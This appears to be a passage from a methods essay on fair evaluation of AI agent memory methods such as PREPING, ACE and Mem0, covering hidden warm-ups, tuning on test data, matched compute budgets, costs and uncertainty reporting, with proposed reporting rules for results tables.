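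Starting ACE-Online with PREPING's memory tests the value of a head start more clearly, because it compares the same online method with and without earlier practice. On Test-Normal, TGC rose by 5.7 points and SGC by 8.3. On Test-Challenge, they rose by 1.8 and 4.3. We would expect smaller gains on the longer test set if the online method gradually makes up for its empty start, but three runs without published spreads can't confirm the pattern. On the two BFCL v3 categories the team tested, the average rose from 58.7 to 64.9.

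### A warm-up hidden behind the same name

The online ACE result of 59.5 discussed earlier includes a warm-up on the training tasks, which a reader of the ACE paper could easily miss. The main table marks the result only as using no correct answers. The warm-up appears in a later ablation table, where the row with the same four scores is labeled "offline warmup". Without the warm-up, online ACE averages 56.1.

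The main table compares ACE's 59.5 with Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9. Zhang and colleagues report running the official version of Dynamic Cheatsheet in its cumulative mode and mention no warm-up for it. They present the warm-up as one of ACE's design choices. This suggests that only ACE had experience from the training tasks.

| Online method | Normal TGC | Normal SGC | Challenge TGC | Challenge SGC | Average |
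|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 65.5 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
| ACE without warm-up | 67.9 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| ACE with warm-up | 69.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 |

ACE's published lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is 7.6 points, but in a like-for-like comparison, without ACE's warm-up, it is 4.2. That smaller lead comes entirely from Test-Challenge. On Test-Normal, Dynamic Cheatsheet is ahead, with a mean of TGC and SGC of 62.2, compared with 59.9 for ACE without the warm-up. The paper's headline advantage of 10.6 points on AppWorld averages the 7.6-point lead with two leads over offline methods. Without the warm-up, it would be about 9.5. ACE is still ahead overall, but the table gives no spread, so we can't tell how reliable a 4-point lead is.

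The name "ACE-Online" also causes confusion across papers. In the PREPING study, ACE-Online starts with an empty playbook, so it corresponds to the 56.1 row, not the 59.5 that readers of the ACE paper will remember. A name such as "ACE-Online, empty start" would prevent this.

### Tuning as hidden task information

Information about tasks can also enter through the people who build a method. If a team tries several settings and keeps the one with the best test score, the test tasks have helped shape the agent's memory, even though the agent has never seen them.

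One such setting in PREPING's filter is the feasibility score of 5 that an attempt needs before it may change the solver memory. Another is the completion score of 4 or more that counts as success. The paper does not say how the team chose these numbers. A team might reasonably use a threshold of 5 on one benchmark and 2 on another because the Validator is stricter on one of them. That would be harmless if the team chose the thresholds by reading practice attempts, but the method would no longer be strictly pre-task if the team chose them by comparing test scores. Readers can't tell which it did unless the paper explains the choice.

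Choi and colleagues checked the Validator against human judges, measuring both the wrongly accepted attempts described earlier and the wrongly rejected ones, which made up 11.1 percent of the attempts that people considered feasible. A team could repeat this comparison at every threshold and pick the one that best balances the two errors, without using any real tasks.

Both papers compare settings on Test-Normal itself. Choi and colleagues compare different amounts of practice and versions of PREPING with parts removed, and Zhang and colleagues vary how many rounds the Reflector may use to revise its analysis.

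| Reflector rounds | Test-Normal TGC | Test-Normal SGC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 61.3 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 72.6 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 65.2 |

The paper's main experiments allow up to five rounds, the setting with the highest mean. Comparisons like this one are a legitimate check on how sensitive a method is to its settings, provided the team had already fixed those settings. Neither paper says whether the team chose its settings before or after the comparison. If a team chooses from such a table and run noise is 2 points, the highest-scoring of four equally good settings will look about 2 points better than it is.

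Task-informed methods can avoid this by choosing their settings on AppWorld's development split. When Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, they checked GEPA's candidate prompts on a separate set of 57 tasks, the same size as the development split in the public release. For a pre-task method, even development tasks are real tasks from the target environment, so the cleanest option is to choose all settings in a different environment, such as BFCL v3, and then run the method on AppWorld unchanged.

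Prompts written by people are harder to keep free of task information. In the PREPING study, every agent's prompt, including Base's, contains a worked AppWorld example and a reminder to go through all pages of a list. The Reflector's prompt lists common causes of failure, such as filtering by the wrong period or forgetting to log in. These hints are the same for all the memory methods, so they don't favour PREPING over ACE. However, the agent still gets some task information from its prompt, so "no tasks" describes only how the memory was built.

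The risk is greater when a prompt describes what practice tasks should look like. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) let an agent explore phone and computer apps, then have a model invent tasks using written guidelines for each domain. One guideline is to create tasks that involve creating, editing or deleting items. They use the results to train models, but a pre-task method could use the same technique to fill a memory. PREPING's task-writing prompt for BFCL v3 specifies tasks that a user could state in one request and that involve inspecting the current state, then retrieving and transforming information. An experienced engineer might write such guidelines for any software, but so might someone who had just read the benchmark's tasks. In the second case, the practice tasks would resemble the test for a reason that no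 information table records. Authors can reduce the doubt by publishing the prompts, as Choi and colleagues do for BFCL v3, and by stating whether their writers had seen the test tasks.

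## Matching budgets and baselines

Two memory methods can have the same information about an environment but differ in the model they run on, the time allowed for each task, the amount of practice, and the care put into their prompts. Any of these differences can raise a score, so a team can credit a gain to the memory only by holding them constant.

| What must match | What can happen otherwise |
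|---|---|
| Language model, in every role | A stronger model solves more tasks even without memory, or writes better advice for a weaker one |
| Agent program and tools | Better prompts, retries or search tools look like better memory |
| Step and time limits | One agent finishes tasks on which the other runs out of time |
| Retrieval components | Better search, or more retrieved text, looks like better memory |
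| Practice budget | More experience looks like a better way of learning from it |
| Tuning effort | The most carefully adjusted method wins |

Tuning effort is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. A team that tries ten prompts for its own method and one for the baseline gives its method the best-of-ten advantage described earlier, which is about 3 points if single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points.

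Some differences are inherent to the methods, so no team can remove them. Direct Memory never executes anything, so it has no steps to match against PREPING's. PREPING builds its memory before deployment, while ACE-Online builds its memory as users wait. In such cases authors can only report the steps, model calls, tokens and money each method used before and during the test.

### A different model, a different time limit

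ACE's headline comparison with IBM's CUGA does not meet the conditions in the first two rows of the table. CUGA ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and ACE ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. CUGA is also a production system with its own agent program, while ACE adds a playbook to the simple program that AppWorld's developers provide. Zhang and colleagues describe the near-tie in averages discussed earlier as a match in their abstract, but they write in their introduction that ACE surpasses CUGA. A footnote rightly calls the comparison only a rough reference, but the abstract does not include this warning. The abstract does call DeepSeek-V3.1 the smaller model, although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1.

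The choice of model can affect scores much more than adding a memory does. In the PREPING study, the agent without memory had a TGC on Test-Normal of 28.0 with GPT-OSS-120B and 69.6 with DeepSeek-V3.2, the lowest and highest of the models tested. This 41.6-point gap is about three times the 14.1 points that PREPING's memory added with DeepSeek-V3.2. A near-tie between ACE and CUGA is therefore weak evidence about which design is better.

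The ACE paper's 17-point gain over an agent without a playbook is much better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues used the same model and agent program for both. That model also filled all three of ACE's roles, so the playbook could not have transferred knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one.

Time limits cause a similar problem. One entry on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard changed the benchmark's timeouts. A longer limit lets an agent finish work that would otherwise count as a failure, so a score under changed limits reflects both the agent's quality and the time it had. Readers can't separate the two unless someone reruns the agent under the standard limits. Anthropic found a 6-point gap between generous and tight computing resources on the same benchmark, which suggests that such settings can affect scores as much as a new method.

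### Changing one component at a time

Retrieval is easier to overlook than the model. Many memory systems store far more text than they put in a prompt, so they must search for the relevant passages. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, and the program picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. PREPING doesn't need retrieval because it puts its whole playbook in the prompt.

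Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, measured how much the embedding model matters. (This is not the Wang who wrote *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.) The test was LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about long chat histories, each with about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens. Wang varied how the history reached the answering model and kept the questions, the answering model and the automatic judge the same. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

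| What the model received | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 500 | 2.2% |
| Random passages | 500 | 3.2% |
| Notes the agent had written itself | 100 | 42.0% |
| Ten retrieved passages, MiniLM embeddings | 500 | 47.2% |
| The full history | 500 | 49.8% |
| Ten retrieved passages, OpenAI embeddings | 500 | 53.4% |

Replacing MiniLM, a small embedding model, with one of OpenAI's raised accuracy by 6.2 points (p = 0.004), with nothing else in the program changed. For example, on a question about the length of the user's commute, the search with MiniLM found a passage from another context that mentioned an hour each way, while the search with OpenAI's embeddings found the correct answer of 45 minutes. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points on three of the six question types, stayed the same on one, and fell by 5.4 and 10.0 points on the other two.

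The same swap changed the conclusion about Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them. The comparison covers 88 questions from two of the six types.

| Method | Correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with MiniLM embeddings | 61.4% | 54 of 88 |
| Mem0 | 72.7% | 64 of 88 |
| Retrieval with OpenAI embeddings | 73.9% | 65 of 88 |

Mem0 beats the first, weaker baseline by 11 points but loses to the second, stronger one by about one point. Wang describes this as a reversal of the conclusion, but the one-point gap is a difference of a single question, with a p-value of 1.0. The 90 percent interval for Mem0's difference from the stronger baseline runs from −10.8 to +8.4 points, so Mem0 could still be clearly better or clearly worse. The result does show that an 11-point lead over a weak retrieval baseline is poor evidence for a memory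 design. The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because Mem0 used a different OpenAI embedding model.

Mem0 and plain retrieval differ more clearly in how much processing they need than in accuracy. Mem0 made more than 1,000 language-model calls and took about two hours to process each history, while plain retrieval made no calls before answering.

Fully controlling a comparison is difficult, even in a study devoted to it. Self-written notes scored 42.0 percent on 100 questions, but the published deficit of 5.2 points is relative to a retrieval score on all 500.

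Comparisons also need to match the amount of retrieved text an agent can read. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment on 100 LongMemEval samples in which an agent searched its complete stored history. It got 35 percent right when it could read 512 tokens of retrieved text and 44 percent when it could read 2,048. That difference is larger than the one Wang found between embedding models. On another set of conversations, the same increase helped more when more history was stored, adding 3.8 points with the full history but only 0.9 with an eighth of it.

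### The exploration baselines in the PREPING study

Choi and colleagues matched practice budgets by counting trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt or exploration. The table shows the budget for each pre-task method.

| | Direct Memory | Random and Guided Exploration | PREPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories on AppWorld | 100, made from documentation | 90 | 100 |
| Trajectories on BFCL and MCP-Universe | 100, made from documentation | 100 | 100 |
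| Average steps per trajectory on AppWorld | none executed | not published | 9.5 |
| Trajectories that could change the memory on AppWorld | 100 | 90 | about 84 |
| Extra model calls | none | none | inventing tasks, judging attempts, summarising the environment |
| Memory-writing prompts | shared | shared | shared |

The explorers had 90 trajectories on AppWorld, one for each training world. That is 10 percent fewer than PREPING had, a difference too small to explain PREPING's 15-point lead. PREPING also wrote its playbook from fewer records than the explorers did, because its Validator rejected 16 percent of the practice tasks as infeasible.

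On BFCL, the explorer often tried to call nearly every available function in a single turn, so the team limited it to three calls per turn. The limit may have helped the baseline, because calling so many functions at once reveals little about how they work together, but it may also have slowed exploration. Only scores without the limit could show its overall effect. Still, adding the limit shows that the team put some work into its baselines.

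The extra calls matter more than the ten missing trajectories. Tests of reduced versions of PREPING complicate Choi and colleagues' explanation that exploration does poorly because it lacks task-level objectives.

| What the memory came from | AppWorld, Test-Normal TGC | BFCL v3, basic category |
|---|---|---|
| Random Exploration | 73.6 | 59.0 |
| Guided Exploration | 74.6 | 55.5 |
| Self-made tasks, unfiltered | 47.8 | 59.5 |
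| Self-made tasks, filtered by the Validator | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| Full PREPING | 83.7 | 65.2 |

Practising on self-made tasks without a filter was far worse than Random Exploration, which has no goals, on AppWorld and about as good on BFCL. PREPING's lead over Random Exploration therefore reflects filtering and the notes that steer practice as well as goals. The unfiltered version is the better baseline for isolating the filter's effect, because it had the same goals and the same number of practice tasks.

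Giving the explorers a filter instead would require a new criterion, because the Validator checks whether a task was feasible and an exploration has no task. Authors can describe this difference but cannot fully remove it.

The Validator also gives the memory-writing prompts a verdict on whether each attempt succeeded, which the explorers' records lack. The verdicts help only a little, and most of the Validator's value comes from keeping bad records out. PREPING's TGC fell from 83.7 to 81.9 without the verdicts, and to 82.5 when the Validator's judgments were hidden from the construction notes.

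### Equal trajectories and equal compute

Two methods can run the same number of trajectories but use very different amounts of compute. The AppWorld explorers decided when to stop, and without step or token counts, readers can't tell whether their trajectories were longer or shorter than PREPING's.

According to PREPING's published costs, attempting 100 practice tasks cost $0.68 and writing memory cost $0.56, which together come to about 1.24 cents per task. Inventing and judging the tasks added $0.35, for a total of $1.59. As a rough estimate, if an exploration also costs 1.24 cents, the same money would have paid for about 128 explorations instead of 90.

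Whether those extra explorations would have mattered depends partly on how quickly practice improves performance. Choi and colleagues varied the number of practice tasks and measured TGC on Test-Normal. The costs below assume that every practice task costs the same.

| Practice tasks | TGC | Gain per ten additional tasks | Approximate cost of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Base) | 69.6 | | |
| 30 | 76.6 | 2.3 | $0.48 |
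| 50 | 80.0 | 1.7 | $0.80 |
| 100 | 83.7 | 0.7 | $1.59 |
| 300 | 84.3 | 0.03 | $4.77 |

After 30 practice tasks, PREPING's 2-point lead over Guided Exploration, which used 90 trajectories, was within the noise. After 50, it was 5.4 points ahead and had cost about $0.80, compared with perhaps $1.12 for the explorations. A larger budget therefore probably doesn't explain PREPING's lead, unless each exploration cost much less than a practice attempt.

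Adding a curve for exploration would make the comparison more convincing. If it levelled off near 75, that would show that more exploration is no substitute for PREPING's kind of practice. If it kept rising, the published gap would be partly due to where the team stopped exploring.

PREPING gained 0.6 points in the last step of its curve, from 100 to 300 tasks. On Test-Normal that is one more solved task out of 168, so the results are consistent with no further gain. Test-Challenge might behave differently, because its tasks need Gmail or Amazon and PREPING had practised little with Gmail.

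Trajectory counts are even less informative in comparisons with ACE. ACE-Online's 585 attempts over the two test sets take about 13,300 steps, 14 times the 950 steps of PREPING's practice. Offline ACE would make 450 attempts in five passes through 90 training tasks, compared with PREPING's 100, so an author who uses offline ACE as a baseline should report the number of passes.

### What accuracy costs

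An agent can often raise its score by calling the model more often. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton therefore argued that researchers should compare agents at a similar cost or plot accuracy against cost. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they found that simple strategies such as retrying after a failure could match elaborate agents for less money. Without these baselines, readers would have credited the elaborate designs with gains that repeated attempts could also produce.

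Princeton's public agent leaderboards later reported cost alongside accuracy. Memory research has been slower to do so. According to Wang, memory benchmarks don't report the resources used to write memory, even though writing can take more than 80 percent of an agent's running time.

Choi and colleagues do publish these costs. In the table, the amount for test tasks is the total minus the other items.

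| Cost in dollars | PREPING, AppWorld | ACE-Online, AppWorld | PREPING, BFCL v3 | ACE-Online, BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing tasks | 0.21 | | 0.07 | |
| Judging attempts | 0.14 | | 0.21 | |
| Attempting practice tasks | 0.68 | | 0.15 | |
| Writing memory | 0.56 | 12.64 | 0.33 | 7.21 |
| Test tasks | 8.52 | 16.01 | 5.75 | 5.61 |
| Total | 10.11 | 28.65 | 6.51 | 12.82 |

With practice included, the ratio is 2.83 for AppWorld, as mentioned earlier, and 1.97 for BFCL v3. Without practice, the BFCL ratio is 12.82/5.75, or 2.23, which matches the published ratio. The AppWorld ratio is 28.65/8.52, or 3.4, but the paper reports 2.99. The gap might come from averaging the two test sets equally instead of weighting them by number of tasks.

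Most of the difference comes from writing memory, which ACE-Online does after every test task. On AppWorld, its test attempts also cost almost twice as much as PREPING's. Caching is one possible reason. The provider charged $0.028 per million tokens for input it had recently processed and $0.28 for new input, and a playbook that keeps changing leaves less text to reuse. But on BFCL, ACE-Online's attempts cost no more than PREPING's, so caching can't be the full explanation.

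Whether practice pays for itself depends on how many tasks follow. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the average cost over N uses of a memory as

average cost = (construction cost + maintenance cost) / N + cost per task

PREPING costs $1.59 to construct and then about 1.5 cents per task. ACE-Online has no construction cost but costs about 4.9 cents per task. PREPING becomes cheaper overall after about 46 tasks (1.59/0.0344). This assumes ACE-Online's cost per task is constant, although its early tasks are probably cheaper because the playbook is still short.

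The break-even point would be enough to choose between the methods only if they performed equally well. ACE-Online solved about 25 more tasks than PREPING on Test-Challenge but five or six fewer on Test-Normal, a net gain of about 20. It also cost $18.54 more, or about 93 cents per additional task solved. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of the tasks, and it may be too much for simple ones like sorting playlists.

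The ranking can also depend on whether methods are compared by token use or response time. In another experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an agent that summarised its memories before answering needed less memory text in the final prompt but took longer to respond. Someone who pays by the token could reasonably prefer a different method from someone who wants a fast answer.

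### Control conditions for memory

Even after counting all the resources a memory method uses, its gain over an agent without memory has several possible explanations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four controls that each rule out one explanation.

| Control | What the agent gets | Explanation it tests | Closest match in the PREPING study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, or a reset memory | The same tasks with no earlier experience | The model could already do the tasks | Base |
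| Full history | All earlier records, unedited | Any text about the past would help as much | None |
| Static retrieval | Passages from a fixed collection | A fixed reference source would do as well as accumulated experience | Direct Memory, roughly |
| Matched compute | The same amount of model use, without the memory | Additional model calls produced the gain | None |

The reset control can also reveal harm that appears only after more experience. The same paper tested Mem0 on a fixed set of 50 questions after different amounts of experience. The agent scored 7.1 points higher with its memory than without it after 64 training dialogues, but 13.9 points lower after 256.

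The full-history control depends heavily on how well the model copes with long prompts. Wang compared full histories with MiniLM retrieval on three models.

| Model | Questions | Retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |

For 188 of the 300 questions, Claude Sonnet replied that it had no such information, although the answer was in its prompt. Almost any memory method would beat a full-history baseline on that model, but the baseline is hard to beat on Gemini. A team that uses a full-history baseline should check that its model can answer questions from long prompts.

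Wang's random passages are a useful fifth control. They raised accuracy only from 2.2 to 3.2 percent, so the benefit of retrieval came from relevant text, not from a longer prompt. The equivalent for PREPING would be a playbook of the same length written for unrelated software.

A no-memory baseline with matched compute would be much harder for ACE-Online to beat than for PREPING. PREPING's practice adds about 19 percent to the cost of its test attempts. With the same extra money, a no-memory agent could retry about one task in five, which is unlikely to produce a 14-point gain. ACE-Online's budget would pay for about three attempts at every task, if an attempt without memory costs about as much as one of PREPING's. The no-memory agent would still have to choose among its attempts without seeing the checker's verdict. In real software, it would also need a way to undo failed attempts, because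 repeating a task could mean sending the same payment three times.

### A fair-comparison protocol in practice

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of six rules for comparing methods that learn from experience. Their own method, FGSE, tests every new lesson on other tasks before it can enter memory.

| Subject | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
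| Model | Same model and agent program, unless a method needs a different program | Step and time limits |
| Tools | Same tools, access and observations | |
| Memory | Same maximum number of stored items and of retrieved items | How long an item may be |
| Updates | Same number of training episodes and of attempts to update | How much computing each update takes |
| Test tasks | No memory built from test tasks | How to include online methods |
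| Checker | Same access during development, under the same budget | Whether every method makes use of it |

The rule on updates has the same weakness as counting trajectories. FGSE may propose three lessons after an episode, and by default it tests each on 40 tasks, comparing the agent's results with and without the lesson. If it runs both sides of every comparison afresh, one episode can lead to 240 further attempts. The same update budget also covers a method that writes down a lesson without testing it, which makes no further attempts.

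The paper's main results table also shows how hard the first rule is to follow. It lists agents that run on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 together. Tang and colleagues ran FGSE on three of these models, so readers can at least compare agents that use the same model. The scores are the mean TGC across AppWorld's two test sets.

| Model | Best other method | FGSE | Lead |
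|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.4 | 74.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 76.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 10.6 |

The smallest lead in the table is over online ACE. Most of the DeepSeek scores for earlier methods are identical to those in the ACE paper, so they probably come from there and not from new runs under the protocol. One exception is online ACE's Test-Challenge score, which is 66.7 in the table and 66.0 in the ACE paper. Online ACE also learns from the test tasks, which the fifth rule forbids. Tang and colleagues say they report methods with much larger budgets separately, but a reader can't assume that every row of the main table followed all six rules.

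None of the rules covers tuning effort. Tang and colleagues chose FGSE's settings on development tasks, so the test tasks did not influence the choice. A seventh rule could require tuning every baseline on the same development tasks, with the same number of trial settings.

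## Reporting rules and what papers do now

Even when a team matches models, information and budgets across methods, readers can't judge the comparison without knowing how many runs each score is based on and what the ± means. Papers often omit these details, and conference checklists allow them to.

### How often papers report uncertainty

The best available count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which a team of 29 specialists helped review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 71 of the papers (16.0 percent) used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. The review's recommendations shorten this to "statistical testing", but a paper could count with uncertainty estimates alone, so the share with a formal test may be lower.

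The figure is approximate because reviewers sometimes disagreed. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement across all questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that many of the differences reported in the other 84 percent of papers may be real, but that these papers lack the analysis needed to support strong claims.

Papers that introduce an agent or a memory method may have different habits, and nobody seems to have counted their runs and error bars in the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues say that a single run per task is standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and that authors too rarely state the number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues note that the original GAIA paper gave single-run results without discussing how much they might vary. Both teams were arguing for more repetition, and neither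 gives a count.

Reporting of run counts and spread varies widely across AppWorld papers, and sometimes within a single paper. Choi and colleagues print three-run means in their main table and put the standard deviations in an appendix. For the version of PREPING that starts from ten training tasks, they report three runs but no spread. For the three other language models, they report neither the number of runs nor the spread. The ACE paper gives no standard deviations for its AppWorld scores. Gupta and colleagues report how often an agent solves a task in multiple runs, but not how many runs they made.

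Memory research on other benchmarks has similar gaps. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, compare four memory methods on questions that may have no answer. They matched the methods well by having each one build its memory from the same 200 examples, keep it fixed during the test and retrieve at most two items per question. They report averages of three runs and put the standard deviations in an appendix "for readability". But in describing the set-up, they don't state whether each run built a new memory, so readers can't tell whether the standard deviations include variation from building the memory.

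Some AI companies do report uncertainty. According to Wang, Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives 95 percent intervals of around 7 points on HumanEval. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points (7 × √2) for the difference to be significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

### What existing rules require

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every paper. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes successive versions of the checklist's question about error bars. In 2023, authors had to say whether they had reported error bars or other information about statistical significance. In 2024, the organisers also asked authors to name the "factors of variability" behind the bars, explain the calculation, state their assumptions and make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.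 Recht objects to this growth, which he calls "statistics creep". But if the PREPING team had explained its calculation, readers of its table would have known directly whether it divided by n or n − 1.

NeurIPS still lets authors leave out error bars. Its instructions for authors (NeurIPS, 2026) call a "No" answer "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, for example that error bars would take too much computing. NeurIPS (2022) allowed the same exemption, but the written justification, then optional, is now compulsory. The organisers also ask authors to consider how far their claims reach if they tested an approach on only a few datasets or "with a few runs", and they tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about such limitations.

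In its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*, the computational-linguistics conference NAACL asked that results involving multiple experiments include the "exact number of training and evaluation runs" and summary statistics such as the mean and variance.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents their findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the draft.

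The second document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models. NIST's announcement of it, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). NIST wants evaluators to say which one they are estimating, because the choice changes the interval. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation across questions by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

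NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each system has an ability and each question has a difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the model treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. NIST applied the approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with the simpler methods. The approach requires more assumptions about the data, but it also provides ways to check some of them.

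In July 2026, ten governments and regional bodies jointly published *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside evaluators. It advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing how many test items and trials to use. It also advises them to record each change they make to prompts or scoring during an evaluation, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. In a comparison of memory methods, this record would show how much tuning each method received.

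### What the rules leave out for agents

An author can follow the 2024 NeurIPS wording exactly and still leave readers unsure what variation the ± measures. One of its examples of a source of variation is an "overall run with given experimental conditions". That description fits both building three memories and testing one memory three times, but these designs can give very different spreads.

NIST's statistical model, as the announcement describes it, splits the variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A playbook that shifts many tasks together fits neither part. An AppWorld version would need at least two further terms:

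log(p / (1 − p)) = method + memory built − scenario difficulty − task difficulty

Three memories per method would be too few to estimate the size of the memory term well. Including the term would still prevent an analyst from treating 1,755 attempts (585 tasks, three times each) as if each had its own memory.

An online method's results also vary with the order of the tasks. The international guidance excludes agent evaluations from its scope, though it says its practices also apply to many of them. Its list of additional issues covers agent reliability, the design of the program around the model and the configuration of the test environment, but not task order or memory construction.

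Bean and colleagues ask for sample size, statistical power and uncertainty estimates in their own checklist. They meant it for people who create benchmarks, so it does not cover what information each method in a results table had beforehand or how an average weights the test sets.

### Seven rules for a results table

The following rules would fill these gaps. None of them sets a minimum number of runs.

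| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Say what each run repeated: the test alone or the memory-building too, and whether the task order changed | Taking the spread of one memory's scores for the spread of the method |
| State the number of runs and the formula behind the ± | Confusing a standard deviation with a standard error |
| Give an interval for every difference the text relies on, and say whether it covers other tasks | Judging a difference by whether two ± ranges overlap |
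| Print each test set separately, with the weights of any average | Missing opposite results behind similar averages |
| Group methods by the information they had, including correct answers and warm-ups | Crediting a method for what it was told |
| Disclose practice, model calls, money and tuning for every method, including baselines | Crediting a method for the resources it used |
| Release the verdict on every attempt, labelled by task, scenario and run | Leaving readers unable to compare methods task by task |

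The first two rules fit in a caption. For PREPING, it could read: "Mean and standard deviation (divisor n − 1) over three runs. Each run built a new memory and tested it once on all 585 tasks."

A result from Tan and colleagues shows why the weights matter. Their joint score weights accuracy on answerable questions at 70 percent and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones, such as declining to answer, at 30 percent. On one dataset, a memory method called AgentKB raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses from 65.3 to 77.0 percent but lowered its accuracy from 64.3 to 56.5 percent. Its joint score was 2.0 points below that of an agent without memory, but would have been 1.9 points above it with equal weights. Readers can calculate this because the team reported both components and the weights.

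### Two rows rewritten

The next table applies the rules to the PREPING and ACE-Online scores. Brackets show 95 percent intervals for run noise, calculated from three runs using the divisor of n inferred earlier. The intervals for the differences use Welch's method.

| | PREPING | ACE-Online | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Normal TGC | 83.7 (82.8 to 84.6) | 80.4 (72.2 to 88.6) | +3.3 (−5 to 11) |
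| Test-Normal SGC | 70.2 (61.1 to 79.3) | 65.5 (50.0 to 81.0) | +4.7 (−8 to 17) |
| Test-Challenge TGC | 72.2 (68.2 to 76.2) | 78.3 (74.6 to 82.0) | −6.1 (−10 to −3) |
| Test-Challenge SGC | 54.7 (46.5 to 62.9) | 60.9 (58.2 to 63.6) | −6.2 (−14 to 1) |
| TGC over all 585 tasks | 75.5 (not computable) | 78.9 (not computable) | −3.4 (not computable) |

PREPING's first interval is probably narrow by chance. If PREPING had the same standard deviation as the agent without memory, 1.7 points, the interval would extend about 5 points on either side. The last row has no intervals because the paper doesn't report the covariances.

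A second table gives the conditions behind the scores.

| | PREPING | ACE-Online |
|---|---|---|
| Information before the test | Documentation and free use of the apps | None |
| Information during the test | None kept in memory | Test tasks in sequence, without correct answers |
| What each run repeated | Building a memory, then one test | One pass over the test tasks, starting from an empty playbook |
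| Practice before the test | 100 invented tasks, about 950 steps | None |
| Cost of writing memory | $1.59 including practice, before the test | $12.64, during the test |
| Cost of the test attempts | $8.52 | $16.01 |
| Task order | Cannot affect the memory | Not stated whether it changed between runs |
| Construction noise on its own | Not computable, since each memory had one test | Not computable, since the playbook changes during the test |
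| Interval for similar tasks | Needs per-task results | Needs per-task results |
| Trial settings during tuning | Not stated | Not stated |

Most of the missing entries are facts the team must have had, such as the order of the tasks and the verdict on each attempt. Per-task results would also resolve a small discrepancy in ACE-Online's Test-Normal TGC, which is 80.4 in the main table and 80.6 in the discussion of practice budgets. These figures correspond to 405 and 406 successes in 504 attempts.

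### The cost of more runs

All seven rules apply to runs that a team has already made, so following them takes some writing time and a data file rather than more runs. The main objection to stricter reporting is the cost of repeated runs, which can be high. The 120 benchmark runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million for each pass over 500 coding tasks.

Better analysis can also replace some runs. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified. With one set of answers from each, a task-by-task comparison gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each task's results over five successive saved versions of the models raised this to 3.5. The training curves already contained those results, so this required no new runs.

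A team with money left over can repeat the test, add tasks or build more memories. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of attempts, adding tasks is better than repeating the same ones. In their example, a team can afford 400 attempts, and the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts. Attempting 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than attempting 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, attempting 400 tasks once each would cut the standard error of the 100-task design by almost half.

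That advice applies only while there are unused tasks, and AppWorld papers commonly use all 585 test tasks already. The alternative is to add a second benchmark. Three runs of PREPING on BFCL v3 cost about $19.50, slightly less than two more runs on AppWorld. The BFCL runs would show whether the method works outside AppWorld, though they would not make the AppWorld score more precise.

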